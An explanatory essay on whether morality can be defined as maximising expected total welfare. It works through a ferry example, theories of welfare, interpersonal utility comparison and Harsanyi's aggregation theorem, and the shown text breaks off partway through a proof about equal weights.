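# Can morality be defined as maximising the welfare of those affected, and would such a definition be universal?

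## The definition and its terms

The expected-welfare definition of morality holds that an act is right if no other act open to the agent has a higher expected total welfare for everyone affected, given the agent's information. Welfare, which many philosophers call well-being, is how well a being's life goes for that being. This definition is a form of utilitarianism, the view that the right act maximises total welfare, counted impartially. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the wider view that the rightness of acts depends only on the value of their outcomes.

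Ideas of this kind date back at least to Mozi, a Chinese philosopher of the fifth or fourth century BCE, who urged his followers to replace partiality with impartial concern and rejected customs, such as lavish funerals, that brought no practical benefit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* describes him as a forerunner, though scholars dispute the label. The English philosopher and reformer Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) gave the first systematic account of utilitarianism, and the first recorded use of the word is in a letter he wrote in 1781. Most of his successors have offered it as a theory of what people ought to do. Using it to define morality is a stronger claim, and saying that the morality so defined is universal goes further still.

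### The formula

In symbols, the agent should choose the act a that makes this quantity as large as possible:

Σ_w P(w | a) × Σ_i W_i(w)

The letter a stands for one of the things the agent could do now, including doing nothing, and w stands for an outcome, one complete way things might turn out. P(w | a), read as "the probability of w given a", is how likely outcome w is if the agent does a, based on what the agent can work out. It is a number between 0 and 1, and for any one act the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. The letter i stands for any one of the affected beings, including the agent, and W_i(w) is a number for how well things go for that being in outcome w. The Greek letter Σ (sigma) means "add up", so Σ_i means adding up over beings and Σ_w means adding up over outcomes.

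To calculate an act's expected total welfare, we add up everyone's welfare within each possible outcome, multiply each total by the probability of that outcome, and add the products. "Expected" here means a weighted average, which often doesn't equal the total in any single outcome.

Suppose Chloe runs a small ferry from an island. Ana wants to cross tonight because her father is dying on the mainland. Ben also wants to cross, but would prefer to sleep first. If Chloe sails tonight, she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of a calm crossing and a 10 per cent chance of a rough one in which all three may come to harm. If she waits, the morning fog is equally likely to clear early or last until noon. The welfare numbers below are invented and use an illustrative scale from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which 10 is as happy as a person could be, 0 is neither happy nor unhappy,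 and −10 is as unhappy as a person could be.

| Act and outcome | Probability | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Probability × total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sail: calm | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Sail: rough | 0.1 | −4 | −8 | −8 | −20 | −2.0 |
| Wait: fog clears early | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Wait: fog until noon | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.0 |

Sailing has an expected total of 14.2 and waiting has 9, so Chloe should sail. (Where such numbers could come from, and whether a 5 for Ben means the same as a 5 for Chloe, is a hard problem in its own right.)

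Ana's expected welfare is 8.6 if they sail and 1 if they wait. For Ben and Chloe it is 2.8 each if they sail and 4 each if they wait. Two of the three, including the one who decides, can therefore expect to do better by waiting until morning, but the definition still favours sailing because Ana would gain more from it than the other two together would lose. This is why "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is a poor summary of the view. The Scots-Irish philosopher Francis Hutcheson introduced the phrase in English in 1725 and Bentham made it famous, but Bentham later backed away from it because it can suggest benefiting a majority however much this harms the rest.

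The verdict also depends on what Chloe believes. Sailing remains the better choice only while she puts the chance of a rough crossing below about 24 per cent. If she sails on her present information, her act is right by this standard even if the sea turns rough.

### Bentham's calculation, and whether anyone has to do it

Bentham set out an early version of this sum in chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He held that the value of a pleasure or pain to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. For judging an act, he added the sensation's fecundity (the chance that more of the same kind will follow) and its purity (the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not). When more than one person is involved, he added a seventh circumstance, extent, which is the number of people the act affects.

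Bentham's procedure starts with one of the people whose interests the act seems to affect most directly. He values each pleasure and each pain that the act appears to produce at first, then those that appear to follow later. The balance between the pleasures and the pains is the act's good or bad tendency for that person. He repeats this for everyone concerned, adds up the good tendencies and the bad ones separately, and takes the balance again to get the act's general tendency for the whole community. Bentham thought none of this was new, since people already value a landed estate by how long they will have it, how certain they are to get it and how soon.

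Bentham's chapter already contains most of the modern formula. Certainty corresponds to P(w | a), extent corresponds to Σ_i, and his repeated "appears" ties the account to what someone can see at the time. But Bentham counted only pleasure and pain, while the formula leaves open what welfare consists of. He also listed nearness in time as a circumstance separate from certainty. The formula has no term for it, so a benefit in fifty years counts as much as an equal and equally probable benefit tomorrow. Finally, Bentham scored one act at a time. Both of Chloe's options have a balance on the good side, so both have a good tendency in his sense. The conclusion that she should sail requires a further premise, that the agent must take the option with the highest score.

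Bentham did not expect anyone to go through these steps before every moral judgment. He asked people to keep the process in view, and thought that real deliberation would be more exact the closer it came to it. Philosophers now make this point by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right whether or not anyone can apply it, from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* traces the distinction to R. Eugene Bales in 1971. The two can differ without contradiction. *Consequentialism*, in the same encyclopedia, gives the example of investment, where total return is what makes an investment good, but the best way for most people to choose may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about returns.

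The expected-welfare definition is a criterion, but an agent could in principle also use it as a procedure because, unlike a criterion based on actual outcomes, it refers to her own information. In practice, Chloe may do better by following a rule such as "no night crossings after a storm warning" than by calculating expected welfare each time. When critics complained that nobody has time to calculate, Bentham's successor John Stuart Mill similarly replied that people can draw on what humanity has already learned about which acts tend to do good. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took seriously the possibility that if people in general would be happier not believing in utilitarianism, the criterion itself might favour keeping utilitarianism secret.

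### Six theses in one formula

The formula belongs to a more general scheme that uses the terms of expected utility theory, the theory that options should be ranked by the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of their outcomes. An agent chooses from a set of acts, and for each act she has her own probabilities over the possible states of the world. She also has a social welfare function f, which gives each state of the world as a whole a single number. She acts ethically if she picks the act that she judges to have the highest value of Σ_w P(w | a) × f(w, a). Looking for more information is always one of the acts, so ignorance excuses her only when finding out was not worth the effort.

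This general scheme rules out very little. Because the act a appears inside f, the function can depend on the kind of act as well as its consequences. If f is −1 for any lie and 0 for anything else, the probabilities no longer affect the sum, and lying scores −1 whatever happens next. This is a crude form of deontology, the family of views on which morality consists in following rules about types of act. The scheme does exclude judging an agent by results she could not have foreseen.

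The definition also leaves f unspecified, and most disagreement in ethics is about f. It doesn't settle how to judge someone who faithfully maximises a mistaken f, such as a fanatic, or whether an agent may trade f off against her own interests.

The expected-welfare definition sets f to the sum of everyone's welfare. This combines several claims that a person could accept or reject separately. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism divides classic utilitarianism into eleven such claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. Six are enough here.

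The definition assumes consequentialism, the thesis that only outcomes matter. If Chloe had promised Ben never to sail at night, breaking the promise would matter only because of its effects, such as Ben's anger or the damage to her reputation. The definition also assumes that only welfare matters in outcomes. The philosopher G. E. Moore accepted consequentialism but rejected the second assumption, because he held that beauty and knowledge, as well as pleasure, are good.

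Adding up welfare is a further step, and anyone who believes that no number of mild headaches could outweigh a death rejects it. Counting everyone equally is a separate step, which prioritarians reject: they add up welfare but give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In the ferry case, maximising total welfare and maximising average welfare favour the same act, because the same three people exist whatever Chloe does. The two can favour different acts when an act changes who will exist.

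The use of expectation is the thesis that readers most easily overlook, but it does not follow from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty explains that someone who ranks outcomes by total welfare could consistently let utility be any increasing function of that total, and so could be cautious about risk. An extremely cautious agent would compare only the worst cases, −20 for sailing against 6 for waiting, and would stay in port. Expectation therefore needs its own argument. In the best-known candidate, the economist John Harsanyi tries to establish it together with the adding of welfare. The use of expectation also separates the definition from the classic version, which in Sinnott-Armstrong's breakdown makes rightness depend on actual consequences.

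Finally, the definition requires the agent to maximise. Someone could accept everything so far and still say that waiting, with its expected total of 9, is good enough. Or they could say only that sailing is better than waiting, without calling either right or wrong. Maximising leaves no room for acts beyond the call of duty, because it always requires the best act, or any one of the best if there is a tie.

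Because these theses are independent, a case that counts against one of them, such as equal weighting, may not count against the other five.

### What it could mean to define morality

A definition of "morality" might be a report of what the word means, a description of the moral codes people have, or a proposed standard for how they should act. How plausible the expected-welfare definition is depends heavily on which of these it is meant to be.

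The definition fails as a report of what "morality" means. A person who says "that would produce the most welfare, but it would be wrong" may be mistaken, but she does not contradict herself as someone who speaks of a married bachelor does. People can also make moral judgments about almost anything. *The Definition of Morality*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Joshua Gert and Bernard Gert revised in 2025, gives the example of someone raised to believe that it is morally wrong for adult men to wear shorts. This belief is odd, but it is recognisably a moral judgment.

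Gert and Gert distinguish two broad senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, it refers to a code of conduct that a society or group endorses, or that an individual accepts for her own behaviour. In the normative sense, it refers to a code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* describes the normative sense more simply as concerning what actually is good or bad, and the descriptive sense as concerning what people judge to be so.

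The definition also describes actual moralities badly, since total welfare captures at best one part of them. Gert and Gert find some concern with limiting harm, at least to certain people, in everything that any society regards as a morality. Moral codes otherwise vary widely. Many give weight to purity, tradition or authority, and some rank group loyalty so high that they do not count serious harm to outsiders as wrong.

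That leaves the proposal of a standard, which is what utilitarians have generally had in mind. Mill defined morality as "the rules and precepts for human conduct" whose observance would best secure a happy existence. His definition concerns rules, whereas the expected-welfare definition assesses individual acts. The twentieth-century utilitarian J. J. C. Smart treated ethics as the study of how it is most rational to behave, and believed that it is always most rational to maximise utility. Both views fit the normative schema, but so does the theory of Immanuel Kant, who seems to have held that lying is never justified, so fitting the schema does not show which theory is correct. Gert and Gert also observe that the more detail one adds about what rational people would endorse, and why, the closer one moves from a definition of morality to a moral theory. By that test the expected-welfare definition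 is a theory, and its defenders still have to argue for it even if they call it a definition.

Some critics think this definition describes something other than morality. It applies to a castaway alone on an island as well as to people who live together, whereas T. M. Scanlon takes morality to be about rules for regulating behaviour that nobody seeking free and informed agreement could reasonably reject. This disagreement is substantive, and deciding what the word "morality" means would not settle it. A defender of the definition who gave up the word could still ask whether people have most reason to maximise expected welfare.

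The two senses of "morality" also correspond to two meanings of "universal". Universal agreement is the factual claim that people everywhere make the same moral judgments. Universal validity is the claim that a moral standard holds for every agent, whether or not the agent accepts it. Moral codes plainly differ, so a person who uses "morality" only descriptively will almost certainly deny that there is a universal morality, as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry remarks. These differences are much weaker evidence against a universal morality in the normative sense, since a standard could be valid for everyone even if no society had ever adopted it.

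## What welfare is and whether it can be compared between people

Philosophers disagree about what the welfare numbers in the formula, W_i(w), should measure. Even if they agreed, Chloe would still have to put Ana's welfare and Ben's on the same scale before she could add them.

Welfare covers only what is good for someone in itself, so it excludes money, which is worth having only for what it brings. Being good for someone differs from being good in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Welfare can be negative, because a life of unrelieved agony can be worse for a person than no life at all. Since W_i(w) covers a whole life, it need not be the sum of how good each moment is. Someone who thinks that a life which improves is better than one which declines,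 even with the same total of good moments, can give the improving life a higher W_i(w).

T. M. Scanlon doubts that there is a single notion of welfare. He accepts that success in one's aims and good personal relations both matter to a life, but thinks no theory is likely to explain what unites them or how to compare them. If he is right, there is no single quantity for morality to maximise. The encyclopedia entry replies that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when they consider a well-paid job far from friends and family.

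### Three theories of welfare

Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted theories of welfare into three kinds. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

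In Bentham's hedonism, a faint pleasure can make up in duration for what it lacks in intensity. In one thought experiment, a soul waiting to be born can choose between eighty years as a fulfilled human being and life as an oyster, with very faint pleasures, for as long as it likes. Bentham's view implies that a long enough oyster life would be better, yet many people say they would refuse it at any length. Mill answered that some pleasures are of higher quality, so that no amount of basic animal pleasure equals the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. Critics reply that something other than pleasantness must make those pleasures higher, in which case Mill's view is no longer hedonism.

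The most famous objection to hedonism comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you don't know you are in the machine. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you outside. Nozick thought we would refuse because we want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people did not make. If only experiences mattered to welfare, refusing would be a mistake.

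Many philosophers have treated this as a refutation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that Dan Weijers found twenty-eight scholars who said so in print. Weijers also put Nozick's scenario to 79 people, and 84 per cent declined to plug in. However, about a third of those who declined did not accept the scenario as described. Some, for example, worried that the machine would break down.

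People may also prefer what they already have. Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along. 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine if their real life would be in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent chose to stay if they would be a millionaire in Monaco. Weijers then asked 82 people about a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and had most of his happiest experiences there. About 55 per cent thought the machine would be better for him.

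In these versions the machine often offers much more pleasure than reality. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) rewrote the stranger's story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let people answer that the lives were equally good, although only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A more serious limitation is that people could choose reality without giving up any happiness. Anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism would do so, so the result shows that people give reality some weight but not how much.

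The studies suggest that most people think contact with reality is good for them but would trade it for enough pleasure. This counts against hedonism if what people value is evidence of what is good for them. A hedonist can answer that people who care about real achievements for their own sake tend to get more pleasure than people who pursue pleasure directly, so the belief that reality matters could be useful even if it is false. Hedonism still has few advocates today, and Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, names the experience machine as one of three objections mainly responsible.

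Desire theories avoid the experience machine objection for most people. Someone who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants from a machine that only makes her believe she is writing one. On these theories, though, the minority who want to plug in would be better off inside. Economists adopted desire theories for the more practical reason that they can infer people's preferences from their choices but cannot observe their pleasure directly.

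Desire theories, which hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants, have most trouble with people whose desires have adapted to what they can get. A woman whose family has always kept her from school and paid work may now want neither. On a desire theory, her life may be going very well, and opening a school would do little for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what those lives are like. It seems possible that his life would have gone better outside the monastery.

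The usual fix is to count only the desires people would have if they were fully informed. This discounts desires that rest on ignorance. But giving the woman something she would want only if she knew more satisfies none of her actual desires. Anyone who insists that schooling would benefit her anyway has in effect adopted an objective list theory. Information may also fail to change her desires, since deprivation can shape what people care about as well as what they know.

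Objective list theories have the opposite problem, because they can imply that something benefits a person who does not want it. John Rawls's famous example is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If the list includes knowledge and friendship but not grass-counting, the theory implies that her life is going badly, however much she enjoys it. Critics call this élitist. Some philosophers therefore propose a hybrid theory, in which the things on the list benefit a person only if she enjoys or wants them. This helps with the mathematician but brings back the problem of the woman who does not want to go to school.

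List theorists also point out that an activity can be good for someone without anyone being entitled to force it on her. This reply is weaker under the expected-welfare definition, because that definition contains no separate ban on interference. If pushing the mathematician back to her theorems would raise total welfare more than any alternative, it would be right to push her. To avoid this, a list theorist would have to put living by one's own judgment on the list and give it a lot of weight.

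The choice of welfare theory can change what Chloe should do. Suppose Ana's father is already unconscious, and Chloe could wait until morning and tell Ana, falsely, that he died before anyone could have reached him. Ana would never discover the lie, and it would spare her a night of anguish. On hedonism, her welfare if they wait might rise to 8 whatever the fog does. That would raise the expected total for waiting from 9 to 16, above the 14.2 for sailing. On a desire theory, Ana still does not get her wish to be with her father, so her welfare if they wait can stay at 2 or 0, depending on the fog, and Chloe should sail. If Ana had no wish to see him, a list theorist who values family ties might still have a reason to sail for her sake, but a desire theorist would not.

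### From a ranking to a scale

The simplest information about someone's welfare is a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. Numbers that record only a ranking form an ordinal scale, and any other numbers in the same order would do just as well. A formula that averages welfare can't use them, because the result depends on which numbers we choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two gambles, each offering an even chance of two outcomes. The first gamble's outcomes are numbered 2 and 4, which average 3, and the second's are numbered 0 and 5, which average 2.5. If only the order matters, we could replace the 5 with 10, and the second gamble would then have the higher average, at 5.

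A cardinal scale records the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng asks you to compare three situations: your present one, the same one plus a bite from a harmless ant, and being thrown into a pool of boiling water. You would rank them in that order, but the gap between the second and third is far larger than the gap between the first and second.

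The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure the strength of a person's preferences from their choices among gambles. Suppose you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. You then choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket that wins Cardiff with probability p and otherwise Amsterdam. You will take the ticket if p is close to 1 and Bangkok if p is close to 0. At some value in between, the indifference probability, you won't mind which you get. If that value is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. If it were 1/10, Bangkok would be only slightly better for you than Amsterdam.

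This method works for all of a person's choices among gambles if, and only if, her preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in her ranking, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
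- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does when each is mixed, with the same probability, with the same third prospect.

Continuity guarantees that an indifference probability exists. Independence lets us replace any prize with a gamble that she finds equally good. For example, if we start with an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam and replace Bangkok with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, the result is a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Every gamble on these holidays reduces in this way to some chance of Cardiff, which is the gamble's expected utility, and she prefers the gamble with the higher chance.

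Each axiom has critics. One problem for completeness is that someone may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. Continuity implies that you would risk your life for ten dollars if the risk were small enough. Although this sounds absurd, people take such a risk when they cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

The best-known difficulty for independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 chances of $2,400 and one chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 of $2,400. The two choices differ only in that 66 chances of $2,400, which both options shared, have become 66 chances of nothing. Under independence, this change should not affect which option people prefer.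 No set of utilities fits both preferences, yet people who hold them do not seem irrational.

Von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities measure strength of preference, so they best suit desire theories of welfare. A hedonist needs a further reason to think these utilities track pleasure. It is also disputed whether they measure welfare at all.

### The missing common unit

The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok becomes 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. The new numbers fit the same choices, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. We can replace a person's utility u with a × u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. Her choices therefore fix her scale except for its unit, which depends on a, and its zero point, which depends on b. They do not link her unit to anyone else's.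 Two people could both rank the cities this way and both be indifferent at 3/4, even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it merely the least bad option.

Now suppose Chloe has to choose between option X, which gives Ana 10 and Ben 0, and option Y, which gives Ana 4 and Ben 5.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Total | Ben, numbers doubled | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
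| Y | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 14 |

X wins by 10 to 9. Ben's numbers would fit his choices equally well if we doubled them, but Y would then win by 14 to 10. Y wins whenever we multiply Ben's numbers by more than 1.2.

Moving Ben's zero point has no such effect, because adding 100 to each of his numbers adds 100 to both totals. As Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains, utilitarians need to compare differences in welfare, such as Ana's gain and Ben's loss, but not levels, such as which of them is better off. Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off requires the reverse. (Zero points do matter to a utilitarian when an act changes who will exist.)

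### Attempts to compare people

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons of welfare between people are impossible, or at least unscientific, because nobody can see into another mind. Most economists came to agree, and many concentrated on changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off, which they could assess without such comparisons. If Robbins was right, the expected-welfare definition would fail, since most acts are better for some people and worse for others, and Chloe could not say that either X or Y was better.

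Ng replies that most people are confident that boiling water would be far worse for one person than an ant bite for another. If they are right, comparison is possible in principle, even if it is hard in practice. But people can be confident about extreme cases without having an exact unit, and the choice between X and Y depends on whether the right multiplier for Ben is above or below 1.2.

Harsanyi starts from the everyday problem of deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. His answer amounts to imagining oneself in each friend's place, with that friend's tastes. In symbols, person i's welfare is V(A_i, R_i), where A_i stands for her resources and R_i for the features of her genes, education and experience that affect what she gets out of them. V represents the psychological laws that connect these to welfare, and Harsanyi takes it to be the same for everyone.

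Harsanyi admits that nobody knows V. People have to rely on rough estimates, and they are most likely to be wrong about those whose background is very different from their own. He thought some cases might be hopeless, such as judging whether admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art really enjoy it as much as they claim. A more basic difficulty is that observing choices can't show which version of V is correct, because a version that doubled the numbers for everyone with Ben's personality would predict the same choices. Harsanyi has to assume that people who are alike in the relevant ways get the same welfare from the same circumstances, but this assumption is little help in comparing people who are not alike.

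Ng looks for a unit of happiness in the limits of perception. Nobody can taste the difference between 2 spoons of sugar in a cup of coffee and 1.9999, and similarly there is a smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth took it as self-evident that these smallest increases are equal for everyone. Ng derives this from the principle that, in a population with an even number of people, an option is better for society if at least half prefer it and nobody prefers the alternative.

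On this principle, noticeable gains for half the population outweigh losses that the other half cannot notice. Ng then considers the limiting case, in which half gain an amount just too small to notice and half lose the same amount, and concludes that social welfare stays the same. Here are two such changes in a population of four, with 1 standing for that amount:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
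|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Another change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Combined effect | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change affects social welfare, so transferring two units from person 4 to person 1 does not affect it either. The same argument works for any two people. A unit therefore counts equally whoever receives it, and social welfare is the plain sum of everyone's units.

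The argument is ingenious, but its starting principle assumes that how much a change matters depends on whether people can notice it. A person who notices smaller differences goes through more steps between misery and bliss, and so gets more weight, even if his feelings are no more intense than anyone else's. Ng's approach also fits badly with VNM utility, which requires indifference to be transitive. Someone may be indifferent between 2 spoons of sugar and 1.95, and between 1.95 and 1.9, but prefer 2 to 1.9.

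Relative utilitarians stipulate a common unit instead of trying to discover one. They give each person's best outcome the number 1 and her worst the number 0, place everything in between by indifference probabilities, and add up the results. Doubling Ben's original numbers then makes no difference. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive this rule from four conditions:

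- Each person's preferences, and the ranking for society, satisfy the VNM axioms.
- If everyone finds one option at least as good as another, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers it, it ranks higher for society.
- For each person, there is a pair of gambles between which she has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.
- If only two people care about a choice, and they want opposite things equally strongly on the 0-to-1 scale, the options are equally good for society.

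An earlier theorem of Harsanyi's shows that the first three conditions lead to a weighted sum of people's utilities. The last condition then makes the weights equal. If the result must be a tie when Ana gains 0.3 and Ben loses 0.3, they must have the same weight.

Karni and Weymark present their scale as a moral judgment, not a measurement of what people feel. They treat everyone as having an equal capacity for welfare, even if people's actual capacities differ, and cite Robbins's 1938 remark that this assumption rests on ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration.

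They also acknowledge that adding an option can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose Ana prefers X and Ben prefers Y, and each scores 1 for the option they prefer and 0 for the other, so the options tie. Now add an option Z that scores −1 for Ana and 0 for Ben. When each person's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 again, Y beats X by 1.5 to 1. If Z instead scores 0 for Ana and −1 for Ben, X beats Y by 1.5 to 1. Z comes last both times, but it determines which of the others wins. We could avoid this by setting 0 and 1 at the worst and best lives a person could have, whatever options are available, but we would then need some way to identify those lives.

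### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Suppose ten hungry people would each gain 5 units of welfare from a loaf of bread, while the monster gains 50 from every loaf, however many it has eaten. If there are ten loaves, giving one to each person produces a total of 50, and giving them all to the monster produces 500. The expected-welfare definition therefore implies that the monster should get all the bread and, for the same reason, everything else, which Nozick thought was unacceptable.

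The example depends on the claim that the monster gains 50 from each loaf where a person gains 5. If Robbins is right, this claim has no scientific meaning, and the definition neither requires nor forbids feeding the monster. VNM utility alone can't establish the claim, since the monster would choose among gambles in the same way if it gained only 0.5 from each loaf.

Harsanyi's method would require an observer to imagine having the monster's psychology. If she concluded that it gained ten times as much from a loaf as a person did, it should get the bread. She might reasonably distrust her judgment about such an unfamiliar mind, but doubt alone would not save the ten people. Even if she thought there was only a one-in-five chance that the monster gained 50 from a loaf, and that otherwise it gained nothing, its expected gain would be 10, twice a person's gain of 5.

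On Ng's view, the monster should get everything if each loaf raises its happiness by ten times as many noticeable steps.

Relative utilitarianism is the only one of these methods that clearly prevents the monster from getting all the bread. The monster's best outcome is having all ten loaves, which counts as 1, so each loaf is worth 0.1 to it. Getting one loaf takes a person who wants only one from 0 to 1. Giving a loaf to each of ten such people therefore scores 10, while giving all ten loaves to the monster scores 1.

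But the same rescaling ignores differences in how much people have at stake. Suppose there are only two options. One gives Ben tea, which he slightly prefers to coffee, and leaves Ana in agony. The other gives Ben coffee and ends Ana's pain. Relative utilitarianism ranks these options as equally good. A scale that tracked the strength of people's feelings would favour ending Ana's pain, but it would also let the monster count ten times as much as anyone else.

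## Harsanyi's argument for adding welfare up

Even if Ana's and Ben's welfare are on the same scale, Chloe still needs a reason to add the two numbers rather than multiply them or look only at the smaller one. Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act and take the balance. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves finds no attempt in Bentham's text to justify summing.

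John Harsanyi offered a justification for adding welfare up in 1955. He started from premises about how to rank gambles, none of which involves adding one person's welfare to another's, and proved that only a sum satisfies all of them. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) suggest that this may be the greatest advance in ethical theory of the twentieth century. They suspect that moral philosophers have largely neglected it because the usual proofs involve mathematics that isn't obvious.

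### The Aggregation Theorem

The theorem concerns gambles whose probabilities are given, in a population that stays the same whatever happens. It has three premises:

- For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person satisfies the VNM axioms.
- The overall ranking of gambles, from better to worse with everyone taken into account, satisfies the same axioms.
- The ex ante Pareto principle holds. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

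It follows that there is a positive weight for each person such that one gamble is better overall than another exactly when it has the higher weighted sum of expected utilities:

Σ_i m_i × EU_i

Here EU_i is person i's expected utility and m_i is her weight. We get the same result if we take the weighted sum within each outcome and then average over outcomes.

Harsanyi stated his premises in terms of people's preferences. Philosophers now often follow John Broome in restating them in terms of what is good for each person, so that the theorem does not depend on a desire theory of welfare. Harsanyi also began with a weaker Pareto principle, which requires only that two gambles are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone. Under this weaker principle, the weights on some people's welfare could be zero or negative.

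Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that uses little more than coin tosses. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only people, and each person's utility is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Let (a, b) be the outcome in which Ana has utility a and Ben has utility b, and let V be the overall utility of an outcome, with V(0, 0) = 0.

One possible outcome gives Ana 0.7 and Ben nothing. For Ana, a certain 0.7 is exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of 1 and otherwise 0, by the definition of VNM utility. Ben gets 0 either way, so the Pareto principle makes (0.7, 0) exactly as good overall as a 0.7 chance of (1, 0) and otherwise (0, 0). Since the overall ranking also follows expected utility, V(0.7, 0) = 0.7 × V(1, 0). The same reasoning works for any other number and for Ben. We call V(1, 0) Ana's weight, m, and V(0, 1) Ben's weight, n.

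To combine the two people, compare these tosses of a fair coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | (a, b) | (0, 0) |
| Apart | (a, 0) | (0, b) |

In both gambles, Ana has an even chance of a or 0, and Ben has an even chance of b or 0. Neither has any reason to prefer one gamble to the other, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. Their expected overall utilities must then be equal:

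½ V(a, b) = ½ V(a, 0) + ½ V(0, b)

Doubling both sides gives V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b), which is m × a + n × b.

More generally, the Pareto principle makes overall utility depend only on each person's expected utility. If a fair coin toss decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values in the two gambles, and so is overall utility. Only a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect comparisons, always behaves like this. Multiplying people's utilities doesn't, because when a and b are both 1, the product has an expected value of ½ in the first gamble and 0 in the second, although each person's expected utility is the same in both. Counting only the worse-off person's utility fails in the same way.

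The proof assumes that outcomes such as (a, 0) and (0, b) are possible whenever (a, b) is. Harsanyi relied on this assumption but did not state it until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it is harmless, because in ethics we can consider situations that are merely possible. Other proofs don't need the assumption, but they may allow more than one set of weights.

### Where equal weights come from

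Nothing so far makes m equal to n. We could double Ben's utilities and halve his weight without changing any ranking, so "equal weights" has no meaning without a common scale. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi's premises establish at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk close the gap with a principle of impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, they are equally good. Suppose Ana is at a high level and Ben at a low one, and then they change places. If overall value stays the same, then

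m × (Ana's utility at the high level − her utility at the low level) = n × (Ben's utility at the high level − his utility at the low level)

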